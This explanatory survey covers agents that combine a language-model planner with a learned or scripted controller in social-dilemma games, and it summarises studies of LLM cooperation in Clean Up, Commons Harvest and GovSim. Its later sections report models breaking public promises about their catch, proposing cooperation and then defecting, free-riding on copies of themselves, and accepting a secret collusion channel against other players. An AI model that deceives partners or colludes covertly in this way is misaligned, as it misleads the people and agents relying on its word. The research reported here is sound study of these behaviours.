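# Agents that pair a language-model planner with a reinforcement-learned controller in social dilemmas

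## The games, the two kinds of agent and the reason for combining them

A two-level language agent plays a game using two programs. A large language model, the planner, chooses what to do next, such as cleaning a polluted river. The second program, the controller, carries out that choice by walking the character to the riverbank, turning it to face the water and firing the cleaning tool. A trained controller learned those moves by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. A scripted controller follows rules that a programmer wrote, usually a path-finding routine. Several agents called "hierarchical", including Hypothetical Minds, have scripted controllers.

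Researchers test these agents in small video games for two or more players. Many of the games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. A language model starts with a cooperative prior, which is whatever tendency to cooperate it picked up from its training text and later tuning. A trained controller has control skill, meaning that it quickly and reliably completes the tasks the planner chooses. Researchers combine the two to see whether one agent can have both the cooperative prior and the control skill.

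### Learning from reward and learning from text

In the reinforcement learning framework described by Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, an agent perceives the state of its environment at each time step and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a numerical reward and a new state. A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in every state. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At a common setting, γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its original value, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent. Discounting matters in social dilemmas because selfish play often brings immediate rewards and does its damage much later.

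Modern agents store the policy in a neural network. At first the agent's moves are more or less random, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that moves that led to more reward become more likely. Training takes a great deal of play. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) trained each agent for a billion steps.

In a game for several players, the learner also needs someone to play with, and the simplest choice is a copy of itself. This method, called self-play, produced the programs that beat human experts at Go, but it is less reliable when the players are on the same side. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the human blunders. In the cooperative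 game, it expects 8 points because it counts on a perfect partner, and the human's blunder leaves both players with 1. Their self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and far worse with a computer model of human play. The pattern was the same, but weaker, when the agents played with real people.

A language model learns from text instead. Its developers train a neural network to continue passages from a very large body of writing, then tune it to follow instructions. It can play a game it never trained on if another program describes the situation in words and turns its reply into a move. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical arrangement. At every step, each model receives the rules, a text version of the 11-by-11 patch of the map around its character, the available moves, a record of recent events and its own notes. It replies with one action and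 at most one edit to the notes. If the reply is malformed, the character stands still.

That arrangement has no controller, so the language model picks every move. With five players, five trials and up to 400 steps in each trial, one episode can take 10,000 calls to the model, many of them just to move a player left or right.

### Overcooked and the Melting Pot games

Overcooked is a commercial video game about cooks in an awkward kitchen. Carroll and colleagues built the simplified version that most research uses. Players put three onions in a pot, leave the soup to cook for 20 time steps, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Every delivery gives all players a reward of 20. The six actions are moving in each of four directions, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the player is facing. Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens that pose different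 difficulties. In *Cramped Room* the players keep bumping into each other, and in *Coordination Ring* they have to agree on a way round a loop. *Forced Coordination* splits the kitchen so that neither player can serve a soup alone. In *Asymmetric Advantages* players do better by taking the jobs that their side of the kitchen makes easy. In *Counter Circuit* the fast method is to pass onions across the counter, but few players think of it at once.

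Melting Pot is a larger collection, with more than 50 games in its 2022 revision. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) introduced it to test how agents interact with players they never trained with. Four of its games recur in work on two-level agents.

*Clean Up* has seven players, an orchard and a river. An apple is worth 1 to the player who collects it. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate. Apples grow more slowly as it rises, and stop growing above a certain level. Players can clean the river only at close range, so they have to leave the orchard and its apples to do it. They can also zap one another, which removes the target from the game for 50 steps.

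In *Commons Harvest* apples are again worth 1 each, and whether a picked apple grows back depends on how many other apples are within two squares. The chance per step is 0.025 with three or more nearby apples, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none. The average wait is therefore 40 steps with three or more, 200 with two and 1,000 with one, and an episode lasts about 1,000 steps. If the players pick every apple in a patch, it never grows back. A lone player would have no reason to take the last apple until the game was nearly over, but when others are playing, anyone who leaves it risks losing it to someone else.

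*Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix* puts the textbook game on a map, in versions for two and eight players. Players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and when one player zaps another, the game calculates their payoffs from the proportions of tokens each holds. Two pure cooperators would get 3 each and two pure defectors 1 each, while a defector who met a cooperator would get 5 and the cooperator 0. Players are rarely pure, since everyone starts with one token of each kind. Suppose one player adds three cooperate tokens and the other adds three defect tokens. The first then holds 80 per cent cooperate tokens and receives 0.84, while the second holds 80 per cent defect tokens and receives 3.84. They would receive 2.76 each if both had added three cooperate tokens, and 1.56 each if both had added three defect tokens. In the eight-player version, players can also choose whom to approach.

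*Collaborative Cooking* is Melting Pot's version of Overcooked, with tomatoes instead of onions. It includes the five kitchens from Carroll and colleagues and adds two larger ones, one for six players and one for nine.

### When a game is a social dilemma

The formal definition of a social dilemma began with games in which each player makes a single choice. A two-player game of this kind has four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) call the game a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and when players also have a reason to defect, which may be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. Prisoner's Dilemma has both, and Chicken has only greed. Stag Hunt has only fear, because a player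 who hunts big game alone gets nothing.

They then extended these inequalities to games that unfold over time, which is the important step for two-level agents. Cooperating in *Clean Up* takes a long series of moves, so the label "cooperative" applies to a whole policy rather than to any one action. Cooperation is also a matter of degree. In their own apple-gathering game, Leibo and colleagues measured how often a player fired its beam at its rival. They classed policies that seldom fired as cooperative and policies that fired often as defecting, while policies in between could be neither.

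For more than two players the usual definition comes from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Write C(ℓ) for the average payoff of the cooperators when ℓ players cooperate, and D(ℓ) for the average payoff of the defectors. A game with N players is a sequential social dilemma when three things hold:

- All-cooperate beats all-defect: C(N) > D(0).
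- All-cooperate beats being exploited, that is, cooperating while the others defect. Hughes and colleagues write this as C(N) > C(0).
- Fear or greed (or both) favours defection. Fear means that D(ℓ) > C(ℓ) when few players cooperate, greed that D(ℓ) > C(ℓ) when many do.

Take five players, and let a cooperator earn 2ℓ − 4 and a defector 2ℓ when ℓ of the five cooperate. One way to picture this is that each cooperator pays 4 to produce something worth 2 to every player, including itself. If all five cooperate, each earns 6. If nobody does, each earns 0. A player who is making up its mind has to remember that by cooperating it raises ℓ by one, so its real choice is between C(ℓ + 1) and D(ℓ), where ℓ now counts the cooperators among the other four:

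| Cooperators among the other four | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 |

Switching from defection to cooperation lowers a player's own reward by 2, whatever the others do, but raises the group's total by 6. The bottom row shows greed, because a player whose four partners all cooperate gets 8 by defecting and only 6 by cooperating. The top row shows fear, because a lone cooperator gets −2 and would get 0 by defecting. That −2 is also well below the 6 each player gets when all cooperate, as the second condition requires. If all five players look only at their own rewards, they will all defect.

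The rules of a game like *Clean Up* don't define C and D, so Hughes and colleagues measured them by forcing some agents into a role in five-player versions of *Clean Up* and *Commons Harvest*. In *Clean Up*, they took the cleaning tool away from the free-riders and gave the others a small share in the group's reward. In *Commons Harvest*, they stopped the cooperators from picking apples where few were left. They then trained the agents and plotted the payoffs, and both games met the definition of a social dilemma.

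The two games require different kinds of cooperation. *Clean Up* is a public goods problem, in which someone has to do unrewarded work, while *Commons Harvest* is a commons problem, in which everyone has to limit how much they harvest.

Standard Overcooked is a common-payoff game rather than a social dilemma. All players receive the same reward, so their interests never conflict. In the notation above, C(ℓ) and D(ℓ) are therefore always equal, and neither fear nor greed is possible. A cook who stands idle still receives the reward of 20 for a soup that the partner made, but gains nothing extra by idling, and helping would have brought the next 20 sooner. In *Clean Up*, by contrast, a player can increase its own reward by leaving the work to others.

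The social dilemmas, by contrast, are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Overcooked and *Collaborative Cooking* can show whether an agent divides the work sensibly, keeps out of the way and adapts to a partner's habits, but not whether it would leave the last apple unpicked or keep cleaning among free-riders without letting them exploit it.

Agapiou and colleagues note that most earlier work on Overcooked trained agents with additional, self-interested rewards, because agents rarely complete a delivery at first and would otherwise learn very little. Melting Pot turns these rewards off by default, and its baseline agents score very low in the kitchen as a result. An agent tested in a pure common-payoff game may therefore have been trained with slightly self-interested rewards.

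### Why combine them, and how

Reinforcement learning on its own does badly in the dilemmas. In experiments by Hughes and colleagues, standard learners failed to reach a good outcome for the group in either game. In the 2021 Melting Pot experiments, the only agents that did significantly better than random play in *Clean Up* were those trained on the average reward of the whole group. But in the Melting Pot version of Stag Hunt, agents trained on a shared reward had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them at test time. Hughes and colleagues instead penalized agents for earning more or less than others, and got more cooperation in both games. In all these cases, the cooperation came from a reward that the researchers had changed.

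A language model has some disposition to cooperate without such rewriting, although Guo and colleagues found that every team of models in their harvest game eventually stripped the orchard. But it lacks practice at moving around, so the combined agent uses it to plan and leaves movement to the reinforcement-learned controller.

A two-level agent for *Clean Up* would work as follows. A program turns the state of the game into a short text describing how dirty the river is, where the apples are and what the other players have been doing. The planner reads this text and chooses a subgoal *g*, such as "clean the river". At each step, the controller receives an observation *o*, often an image or a grid of numbers, and draws an action from π(a | o, g), the probability of each action *a* given *o* and *g*. It continues until *g* ends because the river is clean, the task has become impossible or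 time has run out. The planner then reads a new description and chooses the next subgoal.

Much of this is older than language models. Sutton and colleagues proposed it in 1999 under the name of options. An option is a course of action with three parts: a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their example of opening a door, the option may start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the door is open. A higher policy picks among the options and waits for each to finish. In a two-level language agent, the planner acts as the higher policy, the subgoal names an option, and the controller supplies the option's policy. Sutton and colleagues also allowed options to use a more detailed picture of the state than the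 higher policy has, which is the usual situation when the planner receives a summary and the controller receives the map.

Language adds a new way to name options. Classical methods use a fixed set of options, whereas *HiPER* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, lets the upper level state its subgoals in open vocabulary. An open vocabulary is only useful if the controller understands it, and *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues, 2023) shows one way to achieve this. In its experiment, a single agent had to fetch an apple from behind a gate by finding an object of the right colour and placing it on a sensor. The controller learned to follow short commands by imitating people who were doing so, and the researchers then froze it. The planner was a network that learned partly from human commands and partly from reward,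 and it issued a new command every eight steps. This agent learned the hard versions of the task, whereas a one-level agent with the same data learned only the easy ones. Freezing the controller also prevented the two levels from giving commands such as "drop it" new meanings that people would not understand.

That planner was not a pretrained language model, and there were no other players, so the experiment provides evidence about control but not about cooperation.

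*Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), explains that such a hierarchy can reduce hundreds of small steps to a handful of decisions, which makes planning and learning easier. But an agent that can act only through a given set of options may be unable to carry out the best behaviour. The survey's example is a door that sticks and needs a jiggle that the door-opening skill does not include. *Commons Harvest* has a social version of this problem. If the planner can choose only "collect apples" or "wait", and the controller has learned to collect every apple in sight, the planner cannot request a harvest that spares the last one. The restraint would have to come from the controller or from another subgoal made available to the planner.

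The language model decides whether to clean, share or hold back, and the trained controller carries out those decisions. Researchers hope that the decisions will reflect cooperative tendencies the language model acquired before it was applied to the game, and that the controller will act faster and more accurately than a language model picking single moves.

These are two separate claims. The claim about the prior is that the combined agent still cooperates about as readily as the language model did by itself under the same temptations. It fails if training on game reward teaches the planner to free-ride, or if the controller picks apples on its way to the river because its own training rewarded that. The claim about control is that the agent completes a chosen subgoal faster and more often than it would without the trained controller. A common-payoff game like Overcooked can test this. Testing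 the claim about the prior requires a mixed-motive game and measurements beyond the final score. A team with few apples at the end of *Clean Up* may have had planners that seldom chose to clean, or planners that chose it constantly and controllers that kept missing the dirt.

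## Measuring how cooperative the language model is before building on it

A two-level agent can keep a cooperative tendency only if its planner already has one, so the first step is to test the language model alone. The test has to distinguish the model's stated intention (what it writes about its plans, such as a promise to share the cleaning), its chosen goal (what it sets out to do next, such as going to the river rather than the orchard) and the sustained outcome (the state of the shared resource over the whole game). Only the chosen goal passes from planner to controller, so a model that writes about fairness but always picks "collect apples" would make a selfish planner, while one that keeps choosing to clean but uses the tools badly might make a good one.

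### Setting up the test

The researcher describes the game in text and lets the model either pick single moves or choose goals that a script carries out. Choosing goals is closer to the planner's job. When the model picks single moves, it can look selfish when it is only clumsy. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, teams of the small model Qwen3.5-4B took about 324 of the 400 steps in their first trial to clear a single cell of the river. They cleaned more in later trials, as they learned how the tools worked.

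The instructions need as much care as the interface, because a model may just do what the prompt tells it. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had three agents decide in each of ten rounds whether to pay into a common pool. When the prompt gave the agents a selfish personality, GPT-4o never paid in, Mistral Large did so about 1 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 2 per cent. Those figures mostly measure how closely the models followed the prompt, so a baseline for the cooperative prior should give the rules and payoffs but leave out the agent's character. The language of the prompt can also matter. With a cooperative personality, GPT-4o paid in far more often in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large paid in about equally often in both.

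A model may also recognise a famous game and repeat the approved answer without working out the payoffs, since discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma are common in training text. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by renaming the two actions. The larger models cooperated at or near 100 per cent of the time, whatever the payoffs, when the actions were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect". With the labels "Circle" and "Square", all four models mixed the two actions erratically. A common precaution is to hide the game's name, as in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), where the prompt mentions neither the game nor a prison.

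A stronger check changes the payoffs so that the textbook behaviour is no longer the best choice. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with twelve open-weight models. In one of the games, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected any lower offer. Only R1-Distill, the one model with special training in reasoning, did so consistently. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which fits the human habit better than the new payoffs. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer of 10.

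Bin Tareaf also tested prompt changes that carried no information. Listing the two actions of a Prisoner's Dilemma in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Changes of pure format shifted behaviour significantly in only 8 of 71 comparisons, against 56 of 111 for changes of content. But some content changes might seem harmless to a designer. For example, an instruction to reason step by step cut Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points. A planner's prompt lists subgoals in some order and often includes an instruction to reason, so a cooperation rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

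A high cooperation rate in one game also doesn't predict a high rate in another. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, Qwen3-4B never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma but gave all its points in a four-player public goods game. Qwen3-32B cooperated in 95 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemma rounds, but in the public goods game it gave 15 per cent of its points in the first round and nothing in the last. A designer who wants a planner for *Clean Up* therefore has to test it in a similar game.

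The last thing to vary is who the model plays with. Playing it with copies of itself shows whether a tendency can sustain itself among players that share it. Fixed opponents make models comparable because every model faces the same behaviour, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses scripted strategies for this reason. Teams of different models show whether the tendency survives exploitation.

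### Early results in shared-resource games

GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), simulates a commons with simple arithmetic. A group of agents, usually five copies of one model, fish the same lake for up to twelve months and talk between catches. Other versions replace the lake with a pasture or a polluted river. There is no map or controller, and the agents' interests conflict. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds at most 100 units, whatever remains after each month's catch doubles up to that limit, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5.

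If five agents each take 10 units a month from a full lake of 100, the remaining 50 double back to 100, so they can continue indefinitely and together catch 600 units a year. If one of them takes 20 while the others still take 10, the stock falls to 80 after the first month and 40 after the second, and the same catches empty the lake in the third. The agent taking 20 catches 40 units over the first two months, but would have caught 120 over the year by taking 10 a month.

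Most models failed this test. Only the largest ever kept the resource going, and the best of them did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. *Cooperate or Collapse* identifies communication as a key to success. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to an inability to reason about the long-term effects of the catch. One remedy in GovSim is a hint that states the sustainable limit. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes it as a warning in the prompt that stocks will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a given amount. *Theory of Scene* omits the hint because it supplies reasoning that the agents should produce themselves. Omitting it is the better choice for a baseline, because a test that includes the hint cannot show whether the planner would cooperate without it.

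In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) tested cooperation on a map. They put three language agents into Melting Pot's *Commons Harvest*, a game in which players' interests always conflict. GPT-3.5 did most of the reasoning, and GPT-4 chose the actions. Each action was a subgoal: go to a position, explore, stay put or immobilize another player. A scripted controller handled the movement.

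The experiment consisted of ten simulations under each of five descriptions of the agents' personality. Agents without a description earned the most, agents told to be selfish came next, and agents told to be cooperative earned the least. The cooperative agents seldom attacked anyone, even though a player in this game can protect a tree by zapping someone who is stripping it. The models seem to have taken cooperation to mean not fighting.

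Mosquera and colleagues also measured restraint directly, by recording how often an agent moved towards the nearest apple when it was the last one on its tree. Agents did this about as often under all five descriptions, so telling them to cooperate had changed how they treated one another but not how they treated the trees. The measure is imperfect because it also counts apples that the agent could not see.

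In a harder version, two language agents shared the orchard with two bots trained by reinforcement learning to harvest greedily and attack. The bots earned more on average, although in half of the simulations at least one language agent beat a bot. In another test, the prompt told all the agents that one of them, Pedro, was selfish, and the other two aimed 86 per cent of their attacks at Pedro. The models could act against a free-rider once they knew who it was, but they rarely identified one on their own.

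### Eight recent models in games with hidden rules

OpenSocialJax, the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, extends this work to eight 2026 models and partly addresses the memorisation problem by hiding and varying the rules. In OpenCleanup, the pollution comes in five colours and three shades. An agent makes a cleaning tool by picking up two basic tools in the right order, and only seven of the sixteen possible pairs do anything. Dark waste has to become medium and then light before it can be cleared. Tools can be assigned to effects in about 58 million ways, so no model can have memorised the assignment. But the prompt calls the game "Clean Up", so a model may still recognise the dilemma.

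OpenHarvest has apples in five colours and three stages of ripeness. Agents are not told what the apples are worth or how fast they regrow, and there are about 60 million possible sets of rules. But each agent does learn from the prompt that a patch eaten bare stays bare, as in *Commons Harvest*, and that only its own points count. Agents cannot talk to one another or see anyone else's score.

Each team consisted of five copies of one model and played three episodes per game, without a controller. The map and the rules stayed the same through the five trials of an episode, and agents carried their own notes from one trial to the next.

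Guo and colleagues measured how widely a team shared the cleaning with the "effective number of cleaners", 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the waste cleared. The number is 5 if all five agents clear the same amount and 1 if one agent clears everything. If three agents clear 50, 30 and 20 per cent and the other two clear none, it is 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Claude Opus 5.5 kept the most agents cleaning, but the number fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, which was still learning the tools.

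A falling number can mean that the agents have sensibly divided the work, since a team of separate harvesters and cleaners may collect more apples than five agents that each do both jobs. Guo and colleagues looked at the total amount of cleaning to tell division of labour from free-riding. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept total cleaning high, and their returns stayed steady or rose. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned noticeably less in the fifth trial than in the second, and ate fewer apples as a result.

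| Model | OpenCleanup: cells cleared or lightened in the first 50 steps, trials 2–5 | OpenCleanup: total cleaning, trial 2 to trial 5 | OpenHarvest: points per agent | OpenHarvest: apples eaten at their most valuable stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | slightly down | 13.5 | 72% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 18 | down | 10.2 | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15 | down | 9.3 | 46% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 16 | down | 8.9 | 42% |
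| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10 | down | 8.9 | 37% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 21 | slightly down | 8.6 | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | up | 8.4 | 37% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21 | steady | 8.3 | 35% |

The agents' notes show how free-riding began. In the second trial of one GPT-6-Luna team, an agent ate 39 apples without entering the river and noted that this had worked well. A teammate cleared 49 cells and ate nothing. Both agents ran the same model with the same instructions, so a single "cooperation rate" for GPT-6-Luna would hide that one copy was relying on another's cleaning. Guo and colleagues suggest that the scoring contributed, because an agent that sees only its own apples tends to credit its own harvesting and overlook the cleaning that made the apples grow.

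Every team in OpenHarvest emptied the orchard before the end of every trial. The GPT models and all the open models did so early and did not improve with experience. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard going much longer. After the first trial, one of its agents wrote that it should never take the last three apples of a patch. Its orchards lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, nearly all its agents noted that saving apples was pointless because the others would take them. The others were copies of the same model, and each might have held back if it had expected the rest to do so, but they could not tell each other this.

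A team can score highly in this game without showing restraint. GPT-6-Sol's teams stripped the orchard early but still came second because they picked more of their apples at the right stage of ripeness. The same skill explains part of Claude's lead. Claude's agents earned 0.84 points per apple and GPT-6-Sol's earned 0.73. Dividing the returns by these figures gives roughly 16 apples per agent for Claude and 14 for GPT-6-Sol, so about half of Claude's lead came from earning more per apple and half from picking more apples. Knowledge of the rules made no difference to this lead, since GPT-6-Sol's agents had learned 78 per cent of the apple values and Claude's 76 per cent.

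Guo and colleagues then put Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash together in one game. In OpenCleanup, DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning, while Claude's share of the work grew from trial to trial. Claude's agent kept cleaning even after noting that one of the others never did. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

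In OpenHarvest, Claude's agent, the lone cooperator, still waited for apples to reach their best stage but stopped leaving any to regrow, and the orchard died as early as it did under the other models. A lone cooperator can achieve less here than in a game where it can clean a river for everyone, because it cannot stop the other four players from picking apples.

Claude's persistence in cleaning the river could reflect either a strong cooperative prior or self-interest. To check that their games were social dilemmas, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna agents either a public-spirited or a selfish role and compared the returns. In OpenHarvest, the selfish role brought higher returns regardless of how many of the other agents were public-spirited. In OpenCleanup, a single public-spirited agent among four selfish ones got a higher return than an agent in an entirely selfish team, because there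 are hardly any apples without cleaning. An agent that cares only about its own score may therefore clean when it expects nobody else to do enough. OpenHarvest is the stricter test of a cooperative prior, and there Claude did not maintain its restraint when it played with other models.

### What three seeds can support

Each seed in OpenSocialJax fixes one map and one set of hidden rules. The five trials of an episode share that map, those rules and the agents' notes, and the five agents affect one another. The 75 individual scores for a model in one game therefore come from only three independent episodes.

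Three seeds with five trials each are enough to detect large, consistent effects. The eight models played 120 OpenHarvest trials in total, and the players emptied the orchard in every one. But three seeds are too few to show that any one model is incapable of saving an orchard, since a model that succeeded on half of all maps would still fail on three random ones an eighth of the time. Every model got the same seeds, so no team had an easier map. Even so, if two models were equally good, one would beat the other on all three seeds a quarter of the time. The difference between 8.9 and 8.6 points in the table is therefore meaningless, but Claude's 13.5 is far enough from the other scores to take seriously.

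The lone-cooperator result comes from three episodes with one set of partners. Gemma 4 31B, which had kept cleaning when grouped with copies of itself, did not take part, and a second steady cleaner might have changed what Claude's agent did. The ranking also compares particular configurations of the models, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran with reasoning off and GLM-5.3-Flash ran with it set to low.

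### Cooperating with strangers in conversation

Cooperation can also be tested in plain language, without a map. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which agents met unfamiliar partners in stories. Workers had to decide whether to join a strike, villages negotiated a defence against raiders, merchants haggled over fruit, and friends tried to agree on a pub. A program acting as game master narrated the results of each action. The players' interests partly conflicted, and no agent had a controller.

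All 25 teams had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They could change only the code around it, such as its memory and the questions it answered before acting. The organizers tested each agent both as a resident, where copies of it formed the majority, and as a visitor among players with another strategy. Residents have to withstand uncooperative newcomers, and visitors have to notice and adopt the group's customs.

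On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), the agents averaged 0.426. They did worst in stories that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Only five agents did significantly better than the organizers' "rational agent" baseline. Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher on the practice stories than on the 14 held-out ones, which suggests that the teams had tuned their agents to the practice stories.

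Gemma 2 is a small model from 2024, so the average is weak evidence about current models. The contest is more useful for studying the code around the model, because every team used the same model and the differences between agents came from that code. A planner also includes memory, summaries and instructions, so the designer has to measure the prior of the whole planner rather than of the model alone. The results also show that poor movement can't explain every failure to cooperate, since these agents had nowhere to move.

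### From promise to goal to outcome

In several studies, models announce one thing and do another. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), agents publicly announced how many fish they would catch and then chose their actual catch. A GPT-5-nano agent announced one fish and took five, after working out that the lake would survive it. In roughly 23 to 55 per cent of such broken promises, depending on the model, the agent's reasoning did not mention the announcement.

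*From Apology to Action* (2026) gives examples from a repeated dilemma. Claude proposed that both players cooperate, then defected while its partner kept to the plan. In another exchange, it described mutual defection as cooperation. Gemini and GPT-5.5 sometimes kept their promises to cooperate. These exchanges were selected, so they show that a model's words and actions can differ, but not how often they do.

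A model's refusal, like a promise, can be weak evidence that it is cooperative. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a secret channel for coordinating against the other players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time when the offer described the channel as unfair, and accepted every time when the wording was neutral. The channel was the same in both cases, so the refusals depended on the word "unfair" rather than on how the channel would affect the other players.

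An agent may also choose a goal but fail to achieve it. A GLM-5.3-Flash agent in OpenCleanup ended its second trial with a detailed plan to fetch two tools and clear a particular strip of the river, then cleared nothing in the third. It may have changed its mind or failed to carry out the plan, and researchers can't tell which from the outcome alone. They can check in OpenSocialJax because the agent gives its current goal and a mode, such as "clean" or "harvest", with every move. A trained controller could help if the agent kept choosing to clean and missed, but if it chose to harvest, a better controller would only help it free-ride more efficiently.

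Newer models have narrowed some of these gaps. The agents in Mosquera and colleagues' study approached the last apple about as often whatever the prompt said about cooperation, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 inferred from one trial that it should leave several. Recent models also differ too widely from one another for general claims about "language models". *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) adds self-government to GovSim. In one setting, teams of Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 10.8 rounds on average, and teams of Qwen 3.5 Flash lasted 2.8. The games and prompts changed along with the models, so these results don't measure how much of the progress is due to the models.

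Better reasoning has not reliably made models more cooperative. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* cites a public goods experiment in which reasoning-focused models free-rode more than other models, and *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier work. Reasoning helps a model predict that overuse will exhaust a shared resource, but also that others might do the work of maintaining it.

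Language models differ in when they cooperate, so the general claim that they "are cooperative" is not enough to build on. Some cooperate at first, some keep cooperating with copies of themselves, and Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning among free-riders in a game where doing so may have been in its own interest. For a two-level agent, the useful baseline is how often its particular planner, with its final prompt and list of subgoals, picks the cooperative subgoal when a selfish one would earn it more reward. The designer can measure this by running the planner with a scripted controller and several kinds of partner, and later compare the result with the finished agent's choices.

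## Choosing the subgoals and building the controller that carries them out

A planner can choose only from the subgoals its designer provides, so in a social dilemma the list limits how the agent can cooperate, no matter how strong the language model's cooperative prior is. The designer must also define when each subgoal is complete and decide whether to train the controller, script it, or have a language model write it.

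### What the planner can ask for

In *Clean Up*, a designer might choose "harvest", "clean" and "zap" as the subgoals. The controller carries out "harvest" by collecting apples until it can see none, and "clean" by clearing dirt until the river is clean. A planner with this list can volunteer to clean or zap a free-rider, but it can't reliably take turns. The planner chooses again only when a subgoal ends, and a lone cleaner may never finish because pollution keeps building up, so the first volunteer could end up cleaning for the whole game. This list would worsen a problem that Guo and colleagues found in their experiments, where fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning even though every agent could change jobs at any step.

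A time limit on subgoals makes turn-taking possible. Suppose the list of subgoals contains "clean for 100 steps" and ten players are numbered from 0 to 9. At the start of each 100-step period, each player adds its number to the number of periods already played and looks at the last digit. If the digit is 0, 1 or 2, the player cleans; otherwise it harvests. Players 0, 1 and 2 clean in the first period, players 9, 0 and 1 in the second, and players 8, 9 and 0 in the third. After 1,000 steps, each player has cleaned for 300 steps.

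With the three-item list, the planner also can't hold back, for example to leave apples for a teammate who has been cleaning. It needs "wait" or a limited subgoal such as "harvest three apples". Holding back matters only for fairness in *Clean Up*, but it can determine whether a patch survives in *Commons Harvest*.

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) measured how much a list of subgoals helps. The planners were language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and a scripted controller found the shortest path and made the necessary turns. At each decision, the planner chose from a lettered menu with entries such as "eat apple", "clean dirt" and "go to the river". A program first removed the entries it had learned to recognise as impossible. Even in the two social dilemmas, Mao and Perrault trained the planners on the whole team's apple count, so the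 players' interests did not conflict in training.

These are their results for one of the models, Qwen3-4B, averaged over 20 test games:

| What the model chooses | Trained? | *Clean Up*: apples | Overcooked: deliveries | *Commons Harvest*: apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single moves | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single moves | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subgoals from a menu | No | 0 | 0.2 | 77 |
| Subgoals in its own format, without a menu | Yes | 60 | 0 | 92 |
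| Subgoals from a menu | Yes | 93 | 6.8 | 96 |

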